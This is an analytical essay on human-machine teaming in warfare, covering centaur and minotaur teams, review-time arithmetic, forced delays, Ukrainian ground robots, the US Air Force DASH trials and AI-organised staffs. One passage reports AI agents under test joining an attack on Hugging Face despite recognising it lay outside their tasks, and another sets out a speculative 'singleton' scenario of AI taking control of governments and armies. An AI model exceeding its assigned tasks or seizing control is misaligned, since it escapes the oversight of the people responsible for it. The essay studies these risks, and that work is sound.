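The chess teams that inspired the centaur idea played when people could still correct the programs fairly often. Today's best programs, or engines, are far stronger than any human player. If an engine chose a good move 99.9 per cent of the time, a person who caught half of its errors would still make the play worse overall by spoiling more than about one good move in 2,000. At normal playing speeds, a person who overrules such an engine will almost certainly do more harm than good.

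People have their best chance of improving on an engine's play in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. Most games at the top level now end in draws. Some players may still help by choosing better lines for the engine to examine, but so many draws leave little room for human skill to change the result. Correspondence chess is therefore weak support for the idea that human-machine teams are generally superior.

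War differs from chess in ways that make a chess engine's success less likely to carry over. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules never change. An engine can play millions of practice games, so its makers know how strong it is. A commander has only an estimate of the software's accuracy, mostly from tests and exercises, and the enemy is trying to make that estimate wrong.

Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, notes that AI can beat people at computer strategy games by coordinating thousands of scattered units. He thinks war also requires an understanding of purpose. Software might find a battalion of enemy vehicles in a photograph but not the reason their commander put them there. Ryseff predicts that AI will never understand which adversaries a country should defeat and why, but he offers no test of this prediction. It seems safer to say that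 a commander often has information the software lacks, such as that negotiations are under way.

Chess is therefore a reasonable guide to narrow tasks with plenty of data, such as predicting the path of a mortar shell. People may already add nothing to such calculations, or may soon add nothing. Chess is a much poorer guide to deciding whether an attack serves the aim of a campaign.

### Explanations and training

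Developers often try to improve review by making software explain its recommendations. Ryseff argues that this makes people defer to the AI more without making the human-AI team more accurate. An explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, which he argues is little help to people who don't know how to reach the right one and unnecessary for those who do.

The evidence is less clear than this suggests. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from displays of the AI's confidence. In the 2026 update, teams outperformed unaided people by a wider margin when the AI gave an explanation, but the researchers do not report that explanations helped teams beat the better of the person or the AI working alone. They also warn that the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

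Ryseff also overlooks explanations that cite a fact the operator can check. If a system reports that it classified an aircraft as hostile because it received no friendly signal, an operator who knows that the signalling equipment is faulty has a good reason to hold fire. A general statement that the aircraft "matches a threat profile" contains no specific fact for the operator to check.

Training has better support, though the West Point study does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, took the test three years after the public did, and had done much better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52 per cent). The nine-country results also suggest that a short introductory course could raise people's confidence without improving their judgement, if a little knowledge makes them rely on AI more.

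Ryseff recommends repeated practice with the actual system under realistic conditions, so that people learn how it behaves, as they would with a colleague. This advice fits the inequality well, because the reviewer has to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and general suspicion doesn't help with that. Exercises with hidden faults should record both how many faults people catch and how many correct answers they reject.

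Armed forces also have to choose suitable people to check the AI. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that an army rarely pairs an AI system with someone expert enough to audit it, because commanders want such a system to do something their staff cannot. He adds that an inexperienced leader may defer to the system more than a veteran would. That is a concern for the junior officers of a mosaic force.

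### Forced delays

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, so the figures may not apply to weapon operators.

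A minimum review time would stop someone from approving an attack every second. At five seconds per review, one person could approve at most 12 attacks a minute, so the earlier stream of 30 a minute would need three people. The minimum would also keep a force from claiming that a single officer had reviewed hundreds of targets in a few minutes.

The delay would probably not have prevented the accidents the group uses to argue for it. If the Patriot operator had nearly ten seconds, he already had more than five, and the Patriot might well qualify for the exemption. A pause also would not have told the tactical director that his order would launch a missile. A delay is most useful when the person has something to check during it. The group itself calls time necessary but not sufficient, alongside training, better displays and a culture in which operators expect to question the machine.

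### Independent second sources

A second source can give the reviewer something to check the system's answer against. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a hostile one, and a list of expected flights omits one friendly aircraft in 10. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, both sources will be wrong for only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If the second source is another screen showing the same radar data, both may be wrong together, and the risk could remain at one in 100. A second AI model may add just as little if it was trained on the same data as the first.

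Checking a second source can also cause errors, because that source may be wrong about hostile aircraft. If the operator holds fire whenever the sources disagree, an outdated flight list could keep the operator from firing on an attacker. The force has to decide in advance what happens after a disagreement and whether there is time to settle it.

People can be independent sources too, if they form a judgement before they see the machine's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about research teams, recommends deciding when to collect such judgements and warns that an AI may provide little independent information. But a person who judges every case from scratch saves no time, so this approach is unworkable for a fast stream of targets. People may also cling to a wrong first answer, as the radiologists in the knee study often did. Asking for a person's judgement first may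 work best for a few important decisions, with another person to settle disagreements.

Ryseff suggests designing AI to complement people. Developers find it easiest to train a bomb detector on poorly hidden bombs, which soldiers can already see. A detector that finds fewer bombs overall may be more useful if it finds the ones soldiers miss. This example supports dividing the work instead of having a person repeat the machine's task. In an exploratory result from the 2026 update, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job.

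### Putting human choices into the software beforehand

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that human approval of each strike comes too late. By the time a person decides whether to approve a strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

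SYNTHComm, a proposed alternative, turns a commander's intent into limits and weights that guide the software throughout an operation. In this proposal, the system's behaviour combines slow and fast components. The slow ones, such as the mission's aim and policy limits, should remain stable. The fast ones are reactions to local events, and the weights strengthen or restrain these reactions depending on the circumstances and the acceptable risk. People would exercise authority mainly by designing and adjusting the weights.

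The criticism of late approval is sound, because a commander who sees three plans cannot approve a fourth that the software has already discarded. Mosaic Warfare partly addresses this problem through task orders, and SYNTHComm would let the commander also influence decisions made during the operation.

The mathematics is less convincing, because how quickly a decision changes has little to do with whether it is right. Switching a missile from one radar to another is as fast as switching it from a radar to a church, so the software needs another way to tell the two changes apart. Annett and Giordano propose fuzzy logic, which allows varying degrees of control between human and machine, but they give no worked example or test results.

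In the earlier model, good instructions raise *a* because the software makes fewer choices that its commander would reject. They don't change *c*, the chance that someone catches the remaining errors. Instructions written beforehand are also weakest in situations nobody foresaw, which is where Scharre most wants a human fail-safe. An armed force could set limits in the software for the many routine choices and have people review the few where an error would do the most harm. Somebody would still have to test whether the weights reflect what the commander intended, because the auction example showed that even a simple ranking of two tasks can lead software to a plan the commander would not have chosen.

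## When the machine directs the humans or acts alone

Mosaic Warfare and Centaur Warfighting both put a person in charge of machines. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that the reverse is more likely. In the teams they call minotaurs, software sets the goals and chooses the targets, while people load, carry and repair.

### Why software may lead while people carry

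Chess and mathematics proved easier to automate than seeing, walking and handling objects, which children and animals do without much thought. Early AI researchers had expected the opposite. By this argument, an army may find it easier to replace the officer who picks the targets than the soldier who hauls the shells.

Sparrow and Henschke think the success of drones has obscured how hard physical work is for robots, because an aircraft meets few obstacles and doesn't have to handle anything. On land, a robot has to cope with mud, snow and forest, and somebody has to build fortifications and clear buildings. On a ship, people load the weapons and service the engines, while existing or near-future software could choose the route, run the air defences and rank the targets.

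Some civilian workplaces already divide work this way. In Amazon's warehouses, software stores goods wherever workers can collect them fastest, in no order that a person could learn, so workers need handheld devices to show them what to fetch and where it is. In long-haul trucking, software assigns drivers their loads and routes, sensors report their speed and driving, and some drivers receive automatic penalties. Sparrow and Henschke say such teams have spread partly because they reduce road deaths, but mostly because software could plan routes before it could drive trucks.

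An artillery battery could work similarly. People would tow, set up and load the guns, while software would find and rank targets and perhaps aim and fire. The paper cites a press report that Ukraine had already taken significant steps toward this.

Speed and automation bias both shift decisions from people to software. Faster fighting leaves people less time to decide, so armies delegate more decisions, as Thomas Adams had argued in the same journal in 2001. Automation bias could affect soldiers using a headset that the US Army was developing when Sparrow and Henschke wrote. The headset overlays tactical information on what a soldier sees, and the Army had asked companies about adding target detection and a "digital battlefield assistant". The assistant would at first only give advice, but if it draws on many sensors and is usually right, a soldier who ignores it puts the squad at risk.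 Sparrow and Henschke expect that soldiers will come to feel bound to follow its advice, and that army rules may eventually require them to.

Finally, they argue that competition will lead armies to adopt teams led by software if those teams beat teams led by people. In the long run, armies could also adopt an AI general. AI already plays many wargames well, and they think the main obstacle to an AI general is that simulations still represent terrain, weapons and people too crudely.

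Scharre's main objection to handing over such decisions is that software struggles to judge whether a target is legitimate. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the setting sometimes makes this easy. If every enemy submarine in an area is a lawful target, the software only has to recognise enemy submarines. It would be much harder to judge whether a missile launcher parked beside a block of flats is a legitimate target.

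The warehouses and trucks are good evidence that people will work under software's direction, but weaker evidence that such teams win battles. Amazon arranges its warehouses to suit its software, and no enemy is trying to confuse that software. The paper also describes no trial in which a team led by software fights one led by people.

### Where the team ends

Whether a force looks like a centaur or a minotaur depends partly on what one counts as part of the team. Suppose a rocket crew fires at targets that software has chosen. The crew and the software together form a minotaur. If the team also includes the colonel who told the software what kinds of target to look for, it looks like a centaur.

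In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a recorded discussion with Scharre, Sparrow gave Uber as an example of a machine directing people. He said people had imagined robot taxis that passengers would direct, but instead got human drivers directed by an algorithm. If the system is taken to include the whole company, people are in charge, because they run it. Even an autonomous weapon needs a crew to refuel, repair and rearm it, so Sparrow and Henschke describe such a weapon as the head of a minotaur and its crew as the body.

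The point is correct, but it makes the labels less useful. Almost any force counts as a centaur if the boundary is drawn widely enough to include a government. A gun crew firing at coordinates from headquarters doesn't choose its targets either, even when a human officer chose them. A better way to find out who controlled a particular strike is to ask who could have stopped it and what that person knew at the time.

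Sparrow and Henschke suspect that two weapons usually counted as centaurs, C-RAM (Scharre's main example) and Phalanx (a similar gun that protects ships), are already minotaurs. They reason that an operator who is unlikely to contradict the machine isn't really leading it.

This is a fair test, but counting refusals is a poor way to apply it. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 shots, of which 10 are wrong. A perfect operator refuses those 10, while a bored operator who refuses 10 at random stops an average of 0.1 wrong shots. Both have the same refusal rate of 1 per cent. An exercise with hidden faults would show the difference between them.

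"Minotaur" is also an odd name for C-RAM, even if its operators approve everything, because the gun does the physical work and the operator only presses a button. That arrangement is closer to an autonomous weapon with a short delay than to a warehouse where people fetch goods for a machine.

### Scharre's reply

In the discussion, Scharre accepted much of the argument. He agreed that machines had done better at office work than at moving physical objects, and said that people no longer add anything to a chess engine. He described Kasparov's newer idea of the person as a "shepherd" who picks the right program for each job. In war, a shepherd might choose between a cautious targeting program and a fast one. This is a real decision if the person knows how each program performs, but it doesn't include checking individual targets.

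He disagreed mainly about how much choice people have. He argued that societies decide how to use a technology, and that China and the United States use facial recognition very differently. He thought there might be tasks that only people should do, even if a machine could do them, and he called decisions about the use of force the essence of the military profession.

Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. Scharre estimated in 2023 that AI received about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, although a former defence secretary had called it his top priority. Officers can be attached to the work that defines them. Scharre said that when navies moved from sail to steam, some sailors resisted because they saw their job as climbing masts, not working in an engine room.

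Sparrow doubted that moral objections to putting AI in command would survive competition with an enemy who had done so and was winning. But he had seen the same reluctance among people who expected autonomous weapons to outperform humans. He used to ask them whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would.

Scharre's argument works better for decisions that an institution makes openly, such as ordering a submarine, than for habits. Sparrow was sure that some people in the military were already using chatbots for routine correspondence, some of it important, and he expected this to spread even if the bureaucracy banned AI.

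Sparrow and Scharre also discussed where machines might first direct humans or act alone. Sparrow expected only robots to fight in space, and thought an onboard computer might make the combat decisions on a submarine while one or two mechanics greased the engines and reloaded the torpedoes. He expected people to keep fighting as infantry for a long time. Scharre pointed to computer games such as *StarCraft*, in which AI players move small units so quickly and precisely that developers slow them down to work on longer-term planning. He thought armed forces would readily value such speed but be wary of a strategic move that nobody understood until later.

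Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, who teach at the Army War College, make a similar division in their essay for the Modern War Institute. They expect speed to push armies towards minotaurs. They think this may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, but want strategic leaders to resist it. The division may not hold, because they also argue that even a squad's actions can have strategic effects in fast, AI-assisted war. For example, destroying one launcher is a tactical act, but if the launcher carries nuclear missiles, the enemy may think an attack on its whole deterrent has begun.

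### How the premises look in 2026

Robots still lagged well behind software in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of real household tasks, but 89.4 per cent of a set of simulated ones. AI agents' accuracy on a test of ordinary computer work rose from about 12 per cent to 66.3 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow a script or have a person steering them.

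Command differs from ordinary computer work, though. Directing a battery through a day of fighting requires a lot of multi-step planning, which Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) lists among the tasks at which AI lags. That weakness may not last, since agents' success rate on another test rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent in 2026, according to the same summary.

Ukraine is a harder case for the theory because machines there now do much of the carrying. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were supply runs. The robots carry 200 to 300 kilograms under fire in place of soldiers, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).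 One Ukrainian corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, but people remain essential for many tasks, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026), which relays Reuters.

These robots can do the work without solving the problems that Sparrow and Henschke describe. An operator usually steers the robot from a shelter and watches through its cameras, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026). Because the operator supplies the judgement, this arrangement is much closer to a centaur than to a minotaur. The robot also depends on a radio link that hills, buildings and even trenches can cut.

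People still do physical work around the robots. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes an armed robot that, by the Ukrainian army's account, held a front-line position for 45 days. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or more than twenty times. This evidence supports the prediction that people will keep loading and repairing robots, but not the prediction that software will order them to do it.

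One part of the Ukrainian system does resemble the trucking example. Software logs each successful mission, and the unit earns points it can spend on equipment. A unit short of equipment therefore has a reason to prefer missions that earn points, even though the points are not orders.

Trucking may be moving past the minotaur stage, in which software directs a driver, towards having no driver. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that autonomous vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment. Sparrow and Henschke see a similar risk in war. An army that wanted to avoid minotaurs would need much better robots, and the software that made those robots possible might also be better at command.

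Automation bias is a less certain premise than the paper suggests, because people in the medical and military experiments described in the previous section also rejected a good deal of correct advice. Soldiers might reject less of it than those participants did, since they may have to explain a refusal to a commanding officer.

### A single dominant AI

So far, when the team is defined broadly enough, it has always included a person in charge, even if that person is a head of government. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) speculates about a future in which no person would be in charge, and calls the idea theoretical.

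A "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a single decision-maker at the highest level of human organisation, such as an AI that controlled every government and army. Zweibelson imagines several countries racing to build one. The first to succeed might stop the others by persuading them to give up or attacking them. Unlike in the nuclear arms race, where people kept control of the weapons, people would hand control to the AI, "wittingly or unwittingly".

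Zweibelson's companion article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), describes a gradual loss of human control. People first approve what the machine does, then watch it, then fall behind it. Finally, they live "under the loop", where the machine makes every important decision.

This scenario requires an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and one such system must take control before anyone can stop it. Zweibelson mostly derives the second condition from the first, arguing that people could not contain something so much more intelligent. He placed such a system decades or even centuries away but allowed that it might come sooner. The early stages he describes don't depend on either condition, because an army could move from approving a machine's actions to only watching them with the software it has now.

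### One mission under four arrangements

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile missile launcher. It hides in a wooded valley, drives out to fire and leaves about 12 minutes after it appears. The army could organise the hunt in four ways:

- **Mosaic:** a commander orders the force to find and destroy the launcher, and the control system proposes a search drone, a radio relay and a missile battery.
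- **Centaur:** a pilot leads four drones, one of which finds the launcher.
- **Minotaur:** targeting software picks out the launcher and sends a firing order to a rocket crew.
- **Full autonomy:** people release drones that search the valley and attack any launcher they detect.

The table applies the definitions and rules from earlier sections to this invented case. The minotaur column involves the most guesswork, because Sparrow and Henschke do not say what a crew should do when the software's orders stop arriving.

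| | Mosaic | Centaur | Minotaur | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Commander | Headquarters and the pilot | Senior officers set the aim, software sets each crew's task | People, before launch |
| Who assigns units? | Control system proposes, commander approves | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Who approves the strike? | Commander, by approving the plan | Pilot, for this target | Software | Nobody; software applies preset rules |
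| Who carries it out? | Crewed and uncrewed units | Pilot or a drone | Rocket crew | Drones |
| What if the link fails? | Units continue with the approved plan | Drones follow a preset rule, such as attacking only approved targets | Crew waits, follows its last order or decides for itself | Drones continue and nobody can recall them |
| What if a human objects? | Commander rejects the plan or changes the order | Pilot withholds approval and the drone holds fire | Crew refuses, but software may send the order to another crew | Nothing changes after launch |
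| What if the machine is wrong? | Commander may notice when reviewing the plan | Pilot may notice before the shot | Crew has only coordinates and will probably fire | Attacks continue until the drones run out of weapons or reach a preset limit |

People set the overall goal in all four cases, so an army that promises only to keep humans in charge of its objectives could still use any of the four.

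The differences matter most when something changes shortly before the strike. Suppose a bus full of evacuees stops beside the launcher. The pilot is watching the drone's camera and may see the bus in time. The mosaic commander approved the plan several minutes ago and may hear about the bus only if the order told units to report civilians. The rocket crew is far away and cannot see the valley. The autonomous drones will hold fire only if their designers allowed for such a case.

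A centaur team can do worse than a mosaic force. If jamming cuts off the pilot, and the drones may attack only approved targets, any launcher the drones find afterwards will escape. A mosaic force might still destroy the launcher, because its commander approved the search and the strike together.

The rocket crew also has an advantage when the link fails, because people can consult a map, talk to a neighbouring unit and decide for themselves, provided they still know how. In the U.S. Army War College discussion, Sparrow worried that human generals would lose their skills if machines commanded in real wars, leaving an army without a fallback if the enemy's machines proved better. Junior officers could lose their skills too.

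Full autonomy relies on the limits that people set before launch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents under test took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that agents joined in despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. These were software agents, not weapons, but the incident implies that a force needs barriers the system cannot get around as well as written task limits.

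### How a force drifts into machine direction

A mosaic force turns into a minotaur if its commander stops reviewing the plans, and this can happen gradually.

Suppose the force needs one of the launcher's 12 minutes to detect it, one to plan the strike and six for the missile to arrive. The commander then has four minutes to review the plan. If several launchers appear at once, the commander has to divide those four minutes among the plans, which leaves 80 seconds each for three launchers and 20 seconds each for twelve.

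Armed forces have reportedly worked at that pace. The Modern War Institute essay describes Lavender, an Israeli program that estimated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to a terrorist group. Human analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each person it sent for review, and often checked only that the target was a man.

The commander hunting launchers can save time in several reasonable ways. She has accepted the last hundred plans, so she lets new ones go ahead unless she objects within 20 seconds. If she is busy or her screen fails, a strike that would previously have waited now happens. Next she replaces her separate orders for each launcher with one order covering the whole region. She now makes her main decision before any launcher has appeared.

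Headquarters then notices that the commander's planning staff rarely change a proposal, and moves half of them to other work. The remaining staff don't have time to prepare an alternative plan. The commander still has the legal authority to refuse a strike, and no one has decided that software should command the force, but crews now carry out tasks that software chose and nobody examined.

Blame can add to the pressure to accept the software's recommendations. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation and then loses a base to the launcher has to explain the refusal, while one who accepts a wrong recommendation can point out that everybody else relied on the same software.

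As a centaur team adds machines, control can shift from the human to the software. A pilot with too many drones to check may need software to rank the drones' requests, and the software may later suggest where the pilot's own aircraft would be most useful. If the pilot routinely follows these suggestions, the software is assigning the pilot along with the drones.

An armed force can watch for this by recording how long people spend on each review and whether the staff can still plan without the software. A minimum review time would also help, but if each plan must get at least 80 seconds, one commander facing twelve launchers can deal with only three, and the others may escape and fire again. The force has to decide before a war whether it will accept that risk, because a commander under attack will be strongly tempted to shorten the review.

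## AI in headquarters: operational and strategic decisions

People in a headquarters usually have more time than a gun operator to check the software's work. But they have much less evidence of how good the software is, because large decisions are rare and their results can take weeks to appear.

### What a headquarters decides and how it learns

A headquarters decides what a campaign should achieve, which tasks come first, which units get scarce missiles and fuel, and which attacks carry too much risk of widening the war. In American and NATO headquarters, numbered staff sections prepare these decisions. For example, J2 studies the enemy, J4 handles supplies and J5 plans future operations.

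A C-RAM operator sees within seconds whether the gun has destroyed a shell, but a general who moves air defences from a port to an airfield may wait a month for an attack that tests the decision. If no attack comes, the general can't tell whether the move deterred the enemy or the enemy never planned to attack. If the enemy destroys the port, the cause could be a bad plan, late supplies or bad luck, and the general can't find out what would have happened if the defences had stayed there.

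A planning tool takes a long time to build a convincing record because headquarters fight few comparable campaigns, whereas a gun that shoots down shells can be tested against hundreds of them. Even ten campaigns, more than any headquarters will fight to test a tool, would be weak evidence. A tool no better than a coin toss at picking the better of two campaign plans would still have a 17 per cent chance of being right at least seven times out of ten.

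Success is also harder to define, since an attack can destroy its target and still undermine the war's purpose. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox make this argument about Lavender, the Israeli targeting program, in their Modern War Institute essay. They think its use may have produced the operational effects Israel wanted, but that planning for the end of the war and the peace afterwards was probably missing. They offer no evidence from inside the Israeli command, but the example shows how a tool that developers score by targets hit could look successful while the campaign was going wrong.

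### Where AI enters staff work

AI can merge reports from satellites, drones and other sensors into one picture, draft and compare courses of action, and forecast how the enemy will respond. These jobs use each other's results. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Jensen and Strohmeyer imagine an intelligence team that uses an AI agent to predict the enemy's moves. A second agent uses the prediction to plan artillery fire and checks the plan against ammunition stocks. If the prediction is wrong, the artillery plan may still look sound, and a commander who reviews only that plan will probably miss the mistake.

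The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the best-known American tool of this kind in service. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system shows data from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. NATO bought a version for its operational command in 2025, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to make the system a permanent programme.

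Maven's users approve individual steps, such as the identification of a marked object as a target and the choice of weapon. In 2024 a targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He may have saved that time by spending less of it looking for records, so the figures don't prove that his checks got worse. But 45 seconds leaves little time to ask whether destroying the target would help the campaign, and many such approvals can together shape a campaign that nobody has considered as a whole.

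A headquarters can also lose its extra time in an emergency. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene at an American headquarters in Europe, where a warning of a drone attack appears on Maven. The AI behind the warning has been right all week. Jamming prevents the officer on duty from contacting troops near the drones, and she has 60 seconds to authorise an attack that might start a wider war. She is in much the same position as a Patriot operator, but with more at stake.

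### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published figures on how well software drafts plans. They come from a series of two-week trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, in which companies develop tools alongside military crews in Las Vegas. The crews mostly work on lower-level headquarters problems, such as choosing which aircraft should attack a target, and do not set the aims of a war.

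The DASH 2 experiment, in July 2025, tested AI tools for matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, built tools to help them, and then compared crews with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone, and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each.

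Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the trials, gave more modest figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, but that the software produced only about three times as many plans, ten against three. He may have been describing a single problem or counting differently. He also said that the software's plans weren't necessarily all workable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud that would hide the target.

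DASH 3, in September 2025, asked crews and software for whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives these results:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
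| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Henley does not explain who judged the plans or what counted as "viable and tactically valid". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force did the evaluation itself. "Viable" might mean that the aircraft have enough fuel to reach the target, or that an experienced commander would choose the plan. The second standard is much harder to meet, so the 97 per cent figure is difficult to interpret without the criteria.

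The table also compares the best tool with typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or the best human crew, so the gap between an average tool and an average crew may be much smaller.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told Breaking Defense that the trial deliberately made people work in unfamiliar conditions. They had an hour to solve problems many had never trained for, using unclassified stand-ins for their usual data and about 20 pages of briefing documents. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The software had the same documents, but the developers of the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that the tool could use them. In a real crisis, somebody would have to do that work before the software's speed became useful,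 and the information might change in the meantime.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers announced events such as airfield closures by hand. General Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH 2 was one that ignored cloud. The high score in DASH 3 therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the framework the Air Force uses to produce a plan that units can carry out. If software did all 13 steps, each with a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, only about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97 to the power of 13). People could catch some errors by checking the work between steps, but every check takes time. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use.

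One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good basis for her own work. Players in the CSBA wargames described their control system's plans in nearly the same way. With the best tool, whose plans were valid 97 per cent of the time, a reviewer would have few bad plans to catch and, by the earlier arithmetic of review, would have to be more than 32 times as likely to reject a bad plan as a good one. It's unclear whether crews who produced valid plans less than half the time could do that, although finding a fault in a finished plan may be easier than writing one.

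The trials continued in 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that a government-owned program let competing companies' tools run in the same test. Researchers also collected data on the crew's workload, but Edwards gives no new figures for the speed or quality of the plans.

### Three ways to build a staff around AI

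The CSIS study is about how a whole staff should be organised once AI agents do much of its work. Jensen and Strohmeyer think the current arrangement, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too large and slow. They propose three replacements:

- **Networked staff:** each section, such as intelligence or supply, keeps a few people and gets its own AI agent. The people check what the agents produce before it reaches the commander.
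- **Relational staff:** several groups of agents each write a complete plan, and a commander or senior officer compares the results. One group might plan to defend a valley while another plans to attack first.
- **Adaptive staff:** a small human staff develops options with a planning agent. Other agents keep revising the options as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change.

The commander has the same authority in all three staffs, but people see different parts of the planning. Officers in a networked staff can catch a mistaken fuel estimate before it enters the plan. The commander of a relational staff sees finished plans and can reject one because its whole approach is wrong, but may never learn where its fuel estimate came from. Officers in an adaptive staff see changes to the plan as they happen, but may struggle to say which version the commander approved.

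Jensen and Strohmeyer call the tests wargames, but no human teams played them. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a collection of more than 200 texts on sociology, military history and American and Chinese doctrine. They then prompted the models to design the staffs, list their strengths and weaknesses, and assess how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. Small groups of officers, about ten in each of three workshops, discussed the results. The models also supplied the scores, which averaged:

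| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Reported overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The adaptive staff scored highest overall, but the relational staff won the landing scenario by a clear margin. This contradicts the study's headline finding, repeated in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), that the adaptive staff scored highest in every scenario. The adaptive staff's reported overall average also looks wrong, because its three scenario scores average 4.23, while the other two staffs' scores match their reported averages. The adaptive staff ranks first overall with either figure.

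The differences between the staffs are statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than it would be in an experiment with people. Each staff received 90 scores from the same three models, so the test mostly shows that the models consistently scored some descriptions higher than others. The models had also helped to write the descriptions they were scoring. If they associate words such as "feedback" and "adaptive" with good organisation, they will favour descriptions containing those words each time the prompt is run.

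The researchers call their results illustrative and mainly recommend a long series of real experiments. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which makes the Donovan platform that the study used, and the Pentagon's AI office supported the work. A stronger test would give three groups of officers the same crisis and AI, organise each group differently, and have outside judges score the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

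The discussion of the blockade is more useful than the scores. Early in a blockade, the rules for opening fire may be unclear and one local clash could start a war. Jensen and Strohmeyer think a relational staff might be safer then, because an officer has to choose between competing plans and can notice a political signal the software missed. They still prefer the adaptive staff for any fighting that follows. A headquarters that accepted both judgements would have to reorganise during the crisis, when a change of procedure is most likely to cause confusion.

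### The strategic centaur and the neocentaur

Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox's "strategic centaur" is a senior leader who uses AI to analyse information and predict events while people keep control of the decision. They want these human-AI teams to help regional commanders deter an enemy, prepare the legal authority needed in a crisis, and advise on whether to start a war. Because AI speeds up fighting, they expect the side that moves first to gain a large advantage, but they warn that this belief could tempt leaders to use force too early. An AI adviser that is good at finding chances to strike first could strengthen that temptation, even if a person makes the final decision.

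Their evidence is mostly historical. They cite human-machine chess teams, the use of Lavender, and the French high command of 1940, whose slow and rigid thinking helped Germany win. They also cite effects-based operations, an American approach of the 1990s based on the idea that a few precise attacks could achieve what had previously required large forces. The US military removed it from its doctrine in 2007. These cases give good reason to distrust both slow commanders and promises about technology, but none of them tests whether a senior staff makes better decisions with AI.

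In a later Modern War Institute essay, Barry and Wilcox extend the idea to every level of war and call it the "neocentaur". They worry most about divisions and corps, the headquarters that have to react to a battle while planning the next one. An operations officer told them that a short-handed staff finds it easier "to edit than create". Barry and Wilcox fear that such a staff will accept whatever an AI drafts, and call this gradual loss of control "minotaur drift".

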